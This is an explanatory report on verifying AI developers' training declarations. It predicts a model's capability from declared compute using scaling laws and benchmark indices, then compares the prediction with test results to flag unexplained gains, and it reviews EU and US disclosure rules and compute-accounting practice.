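# Predicting AI capability from declared training to find unexplained gains

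## The method in outline and the terms it uses

Predicting capability from declared training is a way to check an AI developer's account of how it made a model. An outsider uses the account to estimate how capable the model should be, tests the released model, and compares the result with the estimate. If the model does much better than estimated, the developer may have left some of the training out of the account.

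This section considers a developer that has promised, or is required by law, to build tools and not autonomous agents. A tool in this sense answers a question or does a bounded job, then stops. An autonomous agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions. The developer holds the logs, data and code that would settle which of the two it has been training, while outsiders have only its declaration and the released model.

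A tool-only rule would restrict how developers train models, whereas the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act concerns how much computing power they use. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) says that, besides capping computing power, an agreement might forbid certain types of training data or training algorithms. A tool-only rule would forbid agentic training, and explaining that term requires a short account of how developers make a model.

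### How a model gets its abilities

Training a large language model has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. Pachocki, chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, sees most other techniques as ways to harness the intelligence that this process produces.

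Researchers score the predictions by the pretraining loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. Lower is better: a model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale (2 and 4 in these cases), so some authors call the loss "log-perplexity".

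Post-training is all the training that comes after pre-training. It includes fine-tuning, in which the developer shows the model examples of good answers and adjusts it to produce similar ones. It also includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic, Kaplan's company, uses RL to teach models to solve science problems, write code, and behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants.

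Agentic training is post-training on multi-step tasks in which the model uses tools and acts on the results. For example, a developer might give the model a broken program, let it run the tests, read the error messages and edit the files, and then reward it if the tests pass. RL on mathematics problems, where the model thinks and then gives one answer, is not agentic. A tool-only developer can therefore do a lot of RL without breaking its promise. An outsider has to distinguish permitted RL from forbidden RL by examining the finished model.

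### From the declaration to a predicted score

Suppose a developer declares its training compute, a mix of web text and code, fine-tuning on example answers, and RL on mathematics, but no training on multi-step tool use.

The outsider starts with the compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. The outsider can also recompute this figure from the hardware or the size of the model, though these methods have their own errors. Separate figures for each stage of training are helpful. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* notes that the standard approach adds pretraining and post-training compute together, although RL for reasoning often yields more capability per operation than other kinds of post-training. A developer could therefore add a highly effective stage of training and barely change the total.

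The outsider uses a scaling law to predict pretraining loss from compute. To find the law, researchers train a series of models on different compute budgets and fit a curve of loss against compute, which gives an expected loss for a model outside the series. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss is still only a proxy for capability. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, though such a model would predict ordinary text badly.

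The next step relates loss to benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Most benchmarks are informative for only a limited time, which Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* puts at one to three years. Near the bottom or top of a benchmark's range, a large difference in capability between two models may barely affect their scores. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1, in 2025, 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a legitimate score can't be much above 93%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the limited range of any single benchmark by combining many benchmarks into one scale.

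The outsider then adds the effect of the declared post-training, estimated roughly from how much fine-tuning and RL on mathematics have helped other models. This gives a predicted level of general ability, which the outsider uses to predict agentic skill. The usual measure of agentic skill is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and does better on shorter ones.

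Some forecasters skip intermediate steps. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods. Its one-step methods predict an agent's benchmark score directly from an input such as compute or release date. Its two-step methods first predict a general measure of ability, such as the main component that many benchmarks have in common, and then use that to predict the score. Fewer steps leave fewer places for error to enter, but more steps help an investigator see where prediction and result diverge.

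Release date is a poor input for this purpose, however. A forecast from dates is based on the models that developers released, and if most of those had agentic training, the forecast already includes the gains from it that the outsider wants to detect. Compute-based forecasts have the same problem unless the reference models match the declared recipe (the combination of data, architecture and training methods). Suitable reference models may be hard to find because so many leading developers now rely on RL.

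In the last step, the outsider tests the released model on long tasks with tools, and has to choose the prompts, the software around the model and the budget for running it. Researchers call this elicitation, and doing it carelessly will make the model look weaker than it is.

### The residual

The comparison comes down to one number:

r = (observed − predicted) / s

Here "observed" is the test score, "predicted" is the score at the end of the chain, and s is the standard error of prediction. Roughly, s is how far the same procedure typically misses when it predicts models with honest declarations. It has to include error in the compute figure and in each fitted curve, ordinary differences between developers' recipes, and noise in the test.

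Four OpenAI models show the kind of gap that r should measure. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points to two of them, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but very different capability scores, and attributes much of the difference to RL. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article, gives the figures for all four. The scores are on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, and are not interchangeable with ECI scores.

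| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A prediction based only on loss would have put o3's score near GPT-4o's, which is 22 points too low. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o but scored only 10 points higher. Loss could not have revealed the RL because, as Kaplan explains, it does not depend on the RL stage. OpenAI openly presented o3 as a product of RL, so this example does not show that the method can detect undisclosed training. The sample is also small, with four models from one company. And the RL taught the models to reason, which a tool-only developer might be allowed to do.

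Whether 22 points is a large gap depends on s, the chain's typical error. If s is 5 points, r is 4.4 and the gap needs an explanation. If s is 15 points, r is about 1.5, which is not unusual. (Both values of s are made up for illustration.) According to oaoage, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140, so scores can rise by ten points over successive releases without a large change in pretraining.

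A large r means that the model is better than its declared training would predict, by more than the prediction's usual error. It does not identify the cause. The developer may have hidden agentic training, found better data or a more efficient algorithm, or trained the model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation). Test questions may also have leaked into the training data (contamination). An excess in general ability is weaker evidence of agentic training than an excess mainly in long tasks with tools, because better pretraining should raise most scores together.

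The value r is also not the probability that the developer cheated. If the misses followed a bell curve, about 2 in 100 honestly declared models would exceed r = 2 by chance, and a little over 1 in 1,000 would exceed r = 3. Real misses may well have fatter tails. The share of flagged developers that broke the rule also depends on how many developers break it overall, which r does not measure. A small r does not show that a developer followed the rule, because overstating compute raises the prediction and shrinks the gap.

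Some capability does not come from training the model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that much AI governance treats a model's capabilities as mainly a function of training compute and data, and that this approach works less well as more progress comes from "non-model gains", improvements independent of advances in the base model. If an outsider tests a complete product, with its search tools and the computing time it is allowed per answer, the observed score includes these gains. The prediction omits them unless the reference models had the same help.

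The prediction can also become outdated. OpenAI has published the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, and Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Some of this may reflect larger training runs, which a prediction from compute would take into account. If some of it reflects better recipes, a curve from 2025 will make honestly declared models from late 2026 look suspicious. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier change, a 90% acceleration in the best ECI score, to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and RL became prominent. When the whole field speeds up at once, the fair comparison for a new model is with others from the same months.

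### Where the method stands among verification proposals

No complete protocol for this method appears to exist. Researchers who write about verifying AI agreements generally want inspectors to check that declarations of compute use are accurate and somebody to evaluate the models. They do not set out a procedure for predicting a model's score from its declared training and treating a score above the prediction as evidence.

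*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed framework. A verifier confirms that the developer trained and used its models as declared, then evaluates those models for compliance. Separately, the verifier looks for large undeclared uses of compute. The framework relies mainly on security features in AI chips, monitoring devices attached to the chips, and human sources (whistleblowers, interviewees and intelligence agencies).

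Other designs also rely on access to hardware. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips occasionally save snapshots of a network during training and that developers keep enough records to prove to inspectors how each snapshot came about. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips that could certify compute, data, model size and evaluation results without revealing the figures. Such chips could support an agreement to cap capability. Checking a fixed cap differs from measuring a residual, because a model can stay well under the cap and still be far more capable than its declared training would predict.

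When these authors propose evaluations, it is for other purposes. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that countries test each other's models to confirm that progress is slow or to establish some property of a model. They concentrate on pretraining and say that agreements may later need to cover post-training. Wasil and colleagues list ten detection methods, from satellite images to chips that report their own use, and none relies on how capable a released model is. They do cite a precedent for the underlying logic, in which economists compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and inferred that the official figures were too high. Wasil and colleagues apply the idea to the electricity use of data centres.

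Two published checks are closer to this method. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could test whether the performance of a model's checkpoints, the copies saved during training, fits the form of a scaling law. This test is meant to expose forged training records, and it requires the checkpoints. Baker and colleagues also mention scaling-law checks as a defence against developers who pad their declarations with computations they never ran. Such padding would presumably make a model look too weak for its declared compute, whereas this method is meant to find models that are stronger than their declared training predicts.

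The other comes from Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre. They propose that developers estimate training compute in two independent ways, and that a disagreement of more than a factor of ten be treated as evidence of non-compliance. In a footnote, they discuss a proposal that developers predict their models' test results in advance, so that a regulator can see how well they understand what they are building. Like the method in this report, that proposal compares predicted results with actual ones, but the developer makes the prediction, and a wrong prediction is taken as a sign of poor understanding rather than dishonesty.

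The gap in the literature probably exists partly because the evidence is weak by the standards of the field. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that coarse properties such as a model's total training FLOP are not enough to catch covert development. Baker and colleagues warn that scaling laws are imprecise and may hold only in a limited domain. They also note that tests of public products miss systems that a developer never releases, that a dishonest developer may recognise the tests and fake the results, and that behaviour does not directly reveal training history.

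However, unlike every hardware scheme, the residual needs no access to chips or data centres. Baker and colleagues have a category for checks that are too narrow or too easy to evade to be used alone, including "heuristic" evaluations and simple sanity checks on what a company claims to be doing. They include these checks because an attempt to evade one may trigger a more reliable mechanism. A capability excess would fit this category, as grounds for asking a developer to open its training records.

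## What developers declare and how well the compute figure can be checked

A prediction from declared training depends on how much the developer discloses. Laws in the EU, California and New York already require some developers to describe their models, and the EU rules require the most detail about training. But much of that detail goes only to regulators, and a developer can satisfy the rules while saying little about reinforcement learning.

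### What the rules require

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission once the training compute of a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, or once the developer knows that it will. Erben and colleagues recommend that the notice give the length of training, the number and type of chips, how efficiently the developer expects to use them, and the basic architecture, so that officials can check the compute figure. Such a notice would not show which tasks the developer used for RL.

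General-purpose models below that threshold still need documentation. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, includes the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. According to a copy from Dastra, a compliance software company, the form recommends about 400 words on the training process and 200 on the reasons for the main design choices. Its sample answer covers post-training in one sentence, which describes about ten passes over a dataset of human preferences. The developer must also explain how it obtained its data, including which models, if any, it used to generate synthetic training data. The authorities must keep the answers confidential.

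The public gets a separate summary of the training data. Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains that developers must disclose whether they used synthetic data from other AI models and, if so, name those models. This requirement would cover training on a stronger model's answers, but it could easily miss agentic RL, because the model learns from its own attempts and a program can score them.

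Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, run its own evaluations and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An official could therefore compare predicted and measured capability using better data than an outside researcher has.

California's SB 53 requires public reports, but they contain little about training. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists the contents of the "transparency report" that developers must post online: release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use, and assessments of catastrophic risk. None of these covers RL, synthetic data or distillation. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*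 notes that they may redact it to protect trade secrets.

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both start to apply at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If a developer's models stay below that threshold, neither law requires it to report any agentic training, however extensive. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

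### Calculating compute from the model's size

As a running example, suppose a developer declares a model with 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It says it pretrained the model on 12 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text and code, fine-tuned it on example answers, and used RL on mathematics problems. It declares no RL with tools.

An outsider can estimate the pretraining compute from the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. To process one token, the network multiplies and adds roughly once for each parameter, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many. The total is about 6N operations per token:

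C ≈ 6ND = 6 × (14 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP is a tenth of the EU's notification threshold and a hundredth of the American one. The developer would probably still have to document the model in the EU. When the European Commission (2025) set the lower limit for general-purpose models, it looked at models with about a billion parameters, most of which were trained with between 10²³ and 4 × 10²³ FLOP.

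The formula is a good approximation for most language models, although it leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on each token, so N has to be the number of active parameters. An outsider who uses the total will overestimate the compute.

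### Calculating compute from the hardware

The other method starts from the chips:

C = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the developer achieves in practice. Chips lose time waiting for data and for earlier calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues give a typical utilisation of 20% to 60% for language models.

Suppose the developer in the running example also declares 700,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, or about a thousand chips for a month. The H100's peak speed is just under 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so at 40% utilisation the total is again 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But if the outsider doesn't know the utilisation, the total could be anywhere from 5 × 10²³ FLOP (at 20%) to 1.5 × 10²⁴ (at 60%). Even the Commission had to assume a utilisation, 50%, for one model whose documentation gave only the chip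 type and 370,000 chip-hours.

Chips typically run about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so an outsider who guesses the wrong number format will get the peak speed wrong by about a factor of two.

The two methods require different information. Cloud companies and public information about data centres can help confirm the hardware figures, while many developers treat architecture and dataset size as trade secrets. If a developer releases the model's weights, anyone can count the parameters, but they still have to rely on the developer for the number of training tokens. Hardware records cover everything that ran on the chips but don't show what each calculation was for. The 6ND method can assign compute to each stage of training that the developer discloses.

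### How closely the two figures agree

For 23 models with enough published information to use both methods, Erben and colleagues report that the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They also cite earlier work by Sevilla and colleagues, in which the estimates differed by at most a factor of 2 even when some inputs were guesses. That limit may be slightly too low, since the standard deviation among the 23 models was 0.68, which suggests that a few of the pairs differed by more than a factor of 2.

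A factor of 2 in either direction gives the running example a range of 5.0 × 10²³ to 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission expects developers' own estimates to be accurate to within 30%, in their best judgement, which would narrow the range to 0.7 to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would take the geometric mean of the 6ND and hardware figures, which reduces a typical 1.4-fold disagreement between them to an error of about 1.2-fold.

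Comparing the two figures is better at catching arithmetic errors than dishonesty, since both usually come from the developer's records. A developer that wanted to hide a stage of RL could leave that stage's tokens out of one calculation and its chip-hours out of the other. Erben and colleagues therefore also suggest that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Their proposal is close to the method examined here, but it is meant to catch developers that understate their compute, whatever they used it for.

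### Compute that is easy to leave out

Two honest developers can report different totals for the same work because no single rule defines what counts. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count nearly all the compute a project uses, to stop developers from moving work into exempt categories. Erben and colleagues count only calculations that update the final model or depend on its current state. The Commission's rules for models that may exceed 10²⁵ FLOP fall in between.

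| Use of compute | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a teacher model | Left out | Left out | Counted, unless another developer released it openly |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counted, including discarded samples | Left out if other models could reuse the data | Counted |
| Training a separate model to score answers in RL | Left out | Usually left out | Counted |
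| Abandoned experiments | Left out | Left out | Counted |

For smaller models, including the one in the running example, the Commission counts only the compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. This narrower definition arguably leaves out data generation.

Teacher models can account for a large part of the missing compute. A distilled model gains ability from its teacher that its own compute would not have produced. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose reported direct development cost of less than $6 million did not include the cost of training its teacher, DeepSeek-R1.

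Data generation usually takes less compute, but the amount can be substantial. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of the model's pretraining compute budget, and calls this a relatively extreme case. Under the Commission's broader definition, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100. None of that compute counts if the data is publicly accessible.

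When a developer starts from another developer's open model, Casper and colleagues would exempt the compute used to train that model, partly because reliable figures are often unavailable. That may be reasonable for a regulator, but a capability forecast that leaves out the original training will be far too low. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies an existing model takes on a provider's duties under EU rules only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Another company could therefore use up to 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP on agentic training of the model in the running example without having to document it as a provider.

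The compute used to generate rollouts, the attempts a model makes during RL, has to be counted separately. Applying 6ND to the training tokens counts only the compute used to learn from the rollouts, and generating them takes about another 2N operations per token. In some systems, generation takes far more compute than learning. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, used roughly 500 times as much compute to choose each move as to learn from it.

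Even so, a great deal of agentic RL could fit inside the uncertainty about the total. Suppose the developer in the running example secretly ran a million attempts at tasks with tools, averaging 50,000 tokens each, and trained on all of them. Generation and training together take about 8N operations per token:

8 × (14 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is about 0.6% of the declared compute, though the number and length of the attempts are invented and the calculation ignores the extra compute that long inputs require. Some real RL stages have been much larger. Epoch AI puts the RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero at about a fifth of its base model's pretraining compute, and the extra training behind OpenAI's o1 at probably less than a tenth of GPT-4o's. All of these would fit within the Commission's 30% margin, so a developer could leave out agentic training and still declare a broadly accurate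 compute total.

More detailed records would help. Casper and colleagues want developers to produce itemised accounts that auditors can check. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log the chip-hours, type of work, model and data for every computing job. They think strong auditing could limit the error in these disclosures to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. But the logs cover a whole company, and a company with 200,000 H100s uses 700,000 chip-hours in three and a half hours. A 6% error over a year could hide the running example's training run many times over.

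### What Anthropic revealed about its own models

Outsiders often have to estimate compute without any declaration, and some evidence suggests they guess too high. In early December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and chief architect, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. 机器之心 reported him saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and in many cases much less. Kaplan made the same point in the article on pretraining loss and attributed it to rapid improvements in training methods. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) relays a clarification on X that McCandlish's figure includes post-training and RL. It is unclear whether it also includes data generation and teacher models.

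A reply to that post shows how an outside estimate can go wrong. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute, had estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models initially used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After the disclosure, Nesov lowered the assumed number of active parameters from 650 billion to 450 billion and the training data from 120 tokens per parameter to 60. Putting the new assumptions into 6ND gives about 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a quarter of the earlier estimate. Neither input was public, and Nesov had inferred them partly from the expected cost of running the models.

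Anthropic had previously corrected another outsider, the business professor Ethan Mollick. According to a note by Mollick that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces, the company contacted him about an article to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model.

Nesov points out that McCandlish's statement about "most" models could exclude the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable. *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, puts Mythos at about 10²⁷ FLOP, assuming the equivalent of 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic. The same chips would have done about half as much in 16-bit arithmetic, and the estimate doesn't confirm how many chips Anthropic used or for how long.

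Overestimates like these can hide a real unexplained gain, and leaving out a teacher or base model can make an honest developer look suspicious. A factor of 2 is a fair margin of error when the developer has disclosed either the model's size and number of training tokens or the chips used and training time. When an outsider has to guess those inputs, Nesov's revision suggests a margin of at least a factor of 4.

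## Predicting pretraining loss from compute

To turn a compute figure into an expected loss, an outsider needs a scaling law. The standard one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind and reported the results in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average loss per token, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. The other five letters are constants that researchers estimate from their training runs.

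E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of training removes because some text is unpredictable, such as the digits of a stranger's phone number. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having limited text to learn from. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these exponents, doubling the parameters removes about 21% of the parameter term and doubling the tokens removes about 18% of the data term, so each further equal reduction in loss takes more compute than the last.

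For the running example, with 14 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens, the terms are:

A/N^α = 406.4 / (14 × 10⁹)^0.34 ≈ 0.144

B/D^β = 410.7 / (12 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 0.089

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.144 + 0.089 ≈ 1.92

At a loss of 1.92, the model typically gives the right next token a probability of about 15%.

Total compute alone would not have been enough for this calculation, because the same compute can train a small model on a lot of text or a large model on less. Each of these three designs takes 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP:

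| Parameters | Training tokens | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 56 trillion | 0.244 | 0.058 | 1.99 |
| 14 billion | 12 trillion | 0.144 | 0.089 | 1.92 |
| 40 billion | 4.2 trillion | 0.101 | 0.120 | 1.91 |

Errors in the compute figure change the predicted loss only slightly. If the developer used twice the declared compute, split evenly between a larger model and more text, the predicted loss falls by 0.024, and if it used half, the loss rises by 0.027. The factor-of-2 margin on a well-documented compute figure therefore adds an error of roughly 0.025 to the predicted loss.

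The constants can introduce a bigger error. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, reconstructed much of the original data from a figure and refitted the same law. They got E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which give a predicted loss of 1.99 for the running example instead of 1.92. Cutting the compute by a factor of about five would change the prediction by the same amount. The two sets of constants disagree here partly because the running example is far outside the original data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained on at most about 500 billion tokens, and the example uses 24 times as many.

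### Fitting a law on small runs

A developer can do much better than this with its own models, because it can hold the recipe fixed. It trains a series of small models on increasing budgets, keeping the ratio of tokens to parameters roughly constant, and records the final loss of each. With that ratio fixed, a simpler law in compute alone works well:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here c is the irreducible loss and b is negative, so loss falls towards c as compute grows.

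Suppose c is 1.70 and three small runs, at 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, end with losses of 2.34, 2.21 and 2.11 (invented figures). These losses exceed c by 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the excess by a fifth. Two more steps give an excess of 0.33 at 10²³ FLOP and 0.26 at 10²⁴, so the predicted loss for the full-sized model is 1.96. In practice the developer has to estimate c from the same runs, and a small error in c matters more the further the developer extrapolates.

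The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI fitted a law of this form to models that used the same methods as GPT-4 and at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results from it, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a set of internal code very closely.

An outsider who knew the recipe could copy this procedure with little compute. A ten-thousandth of the running example's compute is 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100 at 40% utilisation would perform in about three days. But the outsider would need more detail than "web text and code", including the proportions of the mix, the filtering, the architecture and the training schedule. Developers guard these details closely, so the outsider will usually have to use a curve fitted to somebody else's models.

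Checking the predicted loss is also difficult. Fine-tuning and RL change how a model predicts ordinary text, so the outsider would need the model as it was at the end of pretraining. Many developers release only the finished version, and the predicted loss is then used only to predict a test score.

### How better methods shift the curve

A borrowed scaling curve goes out of date because developers keep finding ways to reach the same loss with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) measured how fast this happens, using results from about 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. The models were all tested on Wikipedia articles or on Penn Treebank, an older standard collection of text, and their training compute spanned more than eight orders of magnitude.

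One version of the standard scaling law replaces parameters N and training data D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with publication year. A later model then behaves as though it had more parameters and data than it really has. Since compute is about 6ND, the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

Under their preferred version of the law, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.7 each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. An earlier study of image recognition by two of the same researchers found a similar rate, a halving every nine months.

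The uncertainty compounds as a curve ages. The constants from Hoffmann and colleagues date from 2022, and the running example is a 2026 model. If the trend in the older data continued for those four years, methods improved by a factor of about 50, with an interval of 11 to nearly 800. Splitting the gain evenly between effective parameters and effective data lowers the running example's predicted loss from 1.92 to 1.81, with a range of 1.77 to 1.85. That range is wider than the range from a factor-of-2 error in compute, and it applies only if the developer is exactly average for its year.

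Most developers do somewhat better or worse than average. The preferred law of Ho and colleagues had an R² of about 0.91 on models not used to fit it, so its typical error was still about 30% as large as the spread of the whole dataset, which covers language models from 2012 to 2023. Predicting a single model's loss across different training recipes and years is therefore much less reliable than OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss.

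The form of the law is also somewhat uncertain. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions. Some let the exponents change, so that new methods could help large models more or less than small ones, and several of these did nearly as well as the preferred version. They generally set E to zero because they could not estimate it well. Choices like these hardly affect the fit to past models, but they could matter a good deal for a model much larger than any in the data.

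Progress also tends to arrive unevenly. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended training smaller models on more text than was then usual. Ho and colleagues estimate that this cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of two to four for the largest models. A developer that adopted the advice would have gained about a year of average progress at once.

More recent evidence from Anthropic consists of statements rather than a fitted rate. According to 机器之心, Kaplan says better methods now contribute so much that a training run's total compute is a much worse indicator of a model's ability than its pretraining loss. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it put no limits on its own research. If he is right, forecasts based on compute will miss most of the difference between the leading developers' models and everyone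 else's.

### OpenAI's loss figures and the break in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published loss figures for a series of 13 models, which outsiders rarely get to see. The company measured all of the models on the same held-out sample of its own code.

The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed for more than three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on the figures, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The loss then dropped quickly, starting with GPT-5.3. 机器之心 gives losses of about 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released by November.

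Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham, their colleague at the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines that meet at a break in February 2026. After the break, the yearly fall in loss is about 0.156, up from about 0.022, or 7.1 times as fast. They left the unreleased model out of the fit, so the steeper line does not depend on it. The ratio is imprecise because there are only 13 models and the first slope is nearly flat. If the loss had been falling by 0.039 a year before the break, the ratio would be four. METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

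Whatever the exact ratio, the old trend would have badly underestimated the fall after the break. Extending the first line for nine months from the break gives a further fall of about 0.02 by November, while the second line gives about 0.12.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic published its own losses on 4 December, in Kaplan's article. 机器之心 lists these values:

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
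| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
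| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview. It then fell by 0.025 in the seven months from Mythos Preview to the November internal model, or about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast. But this comparison relies on an unreleased model, and METR left such models out of OpenAI's trend. The best released model, Fable 5.2, accounts for only 0.013 of the fall since April. Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks the difference may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling.

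*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) relays Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the companies' loss curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. For example, a model will have a lower loss on code than on conversation because code is more repetitive. The figures 0.225 and 0.732 therefore don't show that Anthropic's model predicts text better.

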